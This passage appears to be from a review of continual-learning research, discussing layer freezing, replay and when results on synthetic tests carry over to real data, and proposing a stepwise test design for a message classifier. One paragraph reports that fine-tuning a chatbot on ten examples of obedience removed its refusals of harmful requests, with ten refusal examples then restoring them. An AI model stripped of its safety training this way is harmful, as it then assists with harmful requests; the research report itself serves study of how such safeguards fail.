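Some version of freezing helped in every setting, but the best amount varied. Freezing six layers worked best in the first setting but made results worse in the last two. Outside the chatbot test, the gains were 6 to 8 points, compared with 33 on the invented people. Even those figures are optimistic, because they come from the best of five versions, chosen after seeing the results.

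Zheng and colleagues suggest freezing three to six layers if the new tasks resemble what the model already does, and only one or two layers, after the first task, if the format and knowledge are new. They drew this advice from the same four settings, so it needs testing on others. The chatbot result is also hard to interpret, because freezing six layers may have stopped the model from learning the new behavior, and the figure doesn't measure whether the model learned it. Zheng and colleagues say they don't intend freezing as a defense against such attacks.

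They did find a real counterpart to their recovery test in the chatbot. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of obedience reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals, none of them from its original safety training, then raised the rate to about 99%, so the ability to refuse had apparently survived. But this is weaker evidence than the recovery of invented birthdays, because the ten refusals could themselves teach a model to refuse in general.

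### When does a failure or a success carry over?

Hess and colleagues, who built the simulated city, conjecture that if researchers can't overcome forgetting on synthetic data they fully understand, there is "limited hope" of doing so in the real world. They reason that networks forget because training overwrites stored information with new information, so forgetting should occur with any kind of data. They didn't test whether their results carry over to real streets, and they list this as a limitation.

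Taken literally, the conjecture predicts little, because its condition isn't met. Replay with stored pictures came close to joint training in all three sequences. The conjecture is more useful as the claim that an individual method that fails on simple synthetic data will probably fail on real data too.

A method that fails a synthetic test can be expected to fail in a real application only if the test contains no obstacle that the application lacks. Elastic weight consolidation did worse than no protection at all when the simulated weather changed, which is a good reason to doubt it for an outdoor camera. But each kind of weather came only once in the simulation, in a single block, whereas rain returns in a real city, and this repetition might prevent much of the forgetting. A failure can also come from the artificial material. For example, L2P's poor results on the generated black-and-white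 shapes are weak evidence of how it would do on photographs.

Farthofer and Masana make the opposite inference, expecting a method that succeeds in their extreme stream to succeed in more realistic ones, where classes and combinations repeat more freely. This requires the artificial stream to be at least as hard as the real one in every way that matters. The inference can fail when the data change too. In their own results, PASS beat sequential fine-tuning by 10 points on the wafer maps, which are all centered and the same size, but lost to it by 23 points on the varied photographs in COCO. The difference in pretraining may have contributed to this reversal.

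A failure carries over to harder tests, and a success to easier ones. Most synthetic tests are easier than real use in some ways (clean labels, simple items) and harder in others (classes that never return, no useful pretraining). Before relying on a result, a tester should list both kinds of difference and ask which could have produced it.

Some conclusions depend little on how closely the synthetic data resemble real corpora. The experiment with invented people proves that a model's accuracy can collapse while nearly all the information survives, because one sound example is enough to show that something is possible. Likewise, if a method fails in a stream with stated conditions, anyone who claims that it works in general has to explain the exception. Engineers can also use synthetic tests to learn what to look for in a real classifier, such as forgetting confined to the head.

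Estimating how much a classifier will forget in practice requires real data, because the amount depends on how much the classes overlap, how often they reappear and what the network had already learned. Ranking methods also requires real data, unless the simulation copies the real schedule and starts from real classes. Whether a classifier is fit for use also depends on which mistakes are serious, and a synthetic data generator can't determine that.

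### Adding real features one at a time

Comparing a clean synthetic test directly with a real collection changes everything at once, so a difference in the results has no clear cause. A better design would start with the clean test and add the features of real data separately. For the message classifier, the starting point could be the generated messages about cards and checkbooks, extended to more intents and using invented product names. The tester would then create six variations, each with one change:

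- **Unequal classes:** the intents have the same proportions as the company's real messages.
- **Returning classes:** old intents reappear in later training as often as they do in practice.
- **Changing classes:** customers start to use new words for an old request.
- **Wrong labels:** some of the training labels are wrong, at a rate measured on a sample of real ones.
- **Several labels:** some messages contain two requests.
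- **Familiar names:** real product names, which a pretrained model may know, replace the invented ones.

The generator still determines every correct answer, so the tester can calculate the best possible accuracy for each variation. The tester would run the method of interest, sequential fine-tuning and joint training on each variation, using the same class orders, and record how the gap between joint training and each of the other two changes.

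Features can also interact. For example, wrong labels might do little harm in large classes but a lot in small ones. To detect interactions, the tester would build one version with all six features and six more that each leave out one feature. With the clean version and the six single-feature versions, there would be 14. Training three learners five times each on every version would take 210 runs, compared with 960 for all possible combinations of features.

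The next step is to have people rewrite the messages in their own words. This makes the wording real, but it should come after the other changes because the best possible accuracy is then no longer known exactly. Before testing on the company's actual messages, the tester writes down a prediction of the gap to joint training on them. Several people should check the labels of the real test messages, so that labeling mistakes don't account for a difference. If the prediction is far off, the real messages contain something important that the six variations left out, and the best place to look for it is in the messages on which the classifier did unexpectedly badly.
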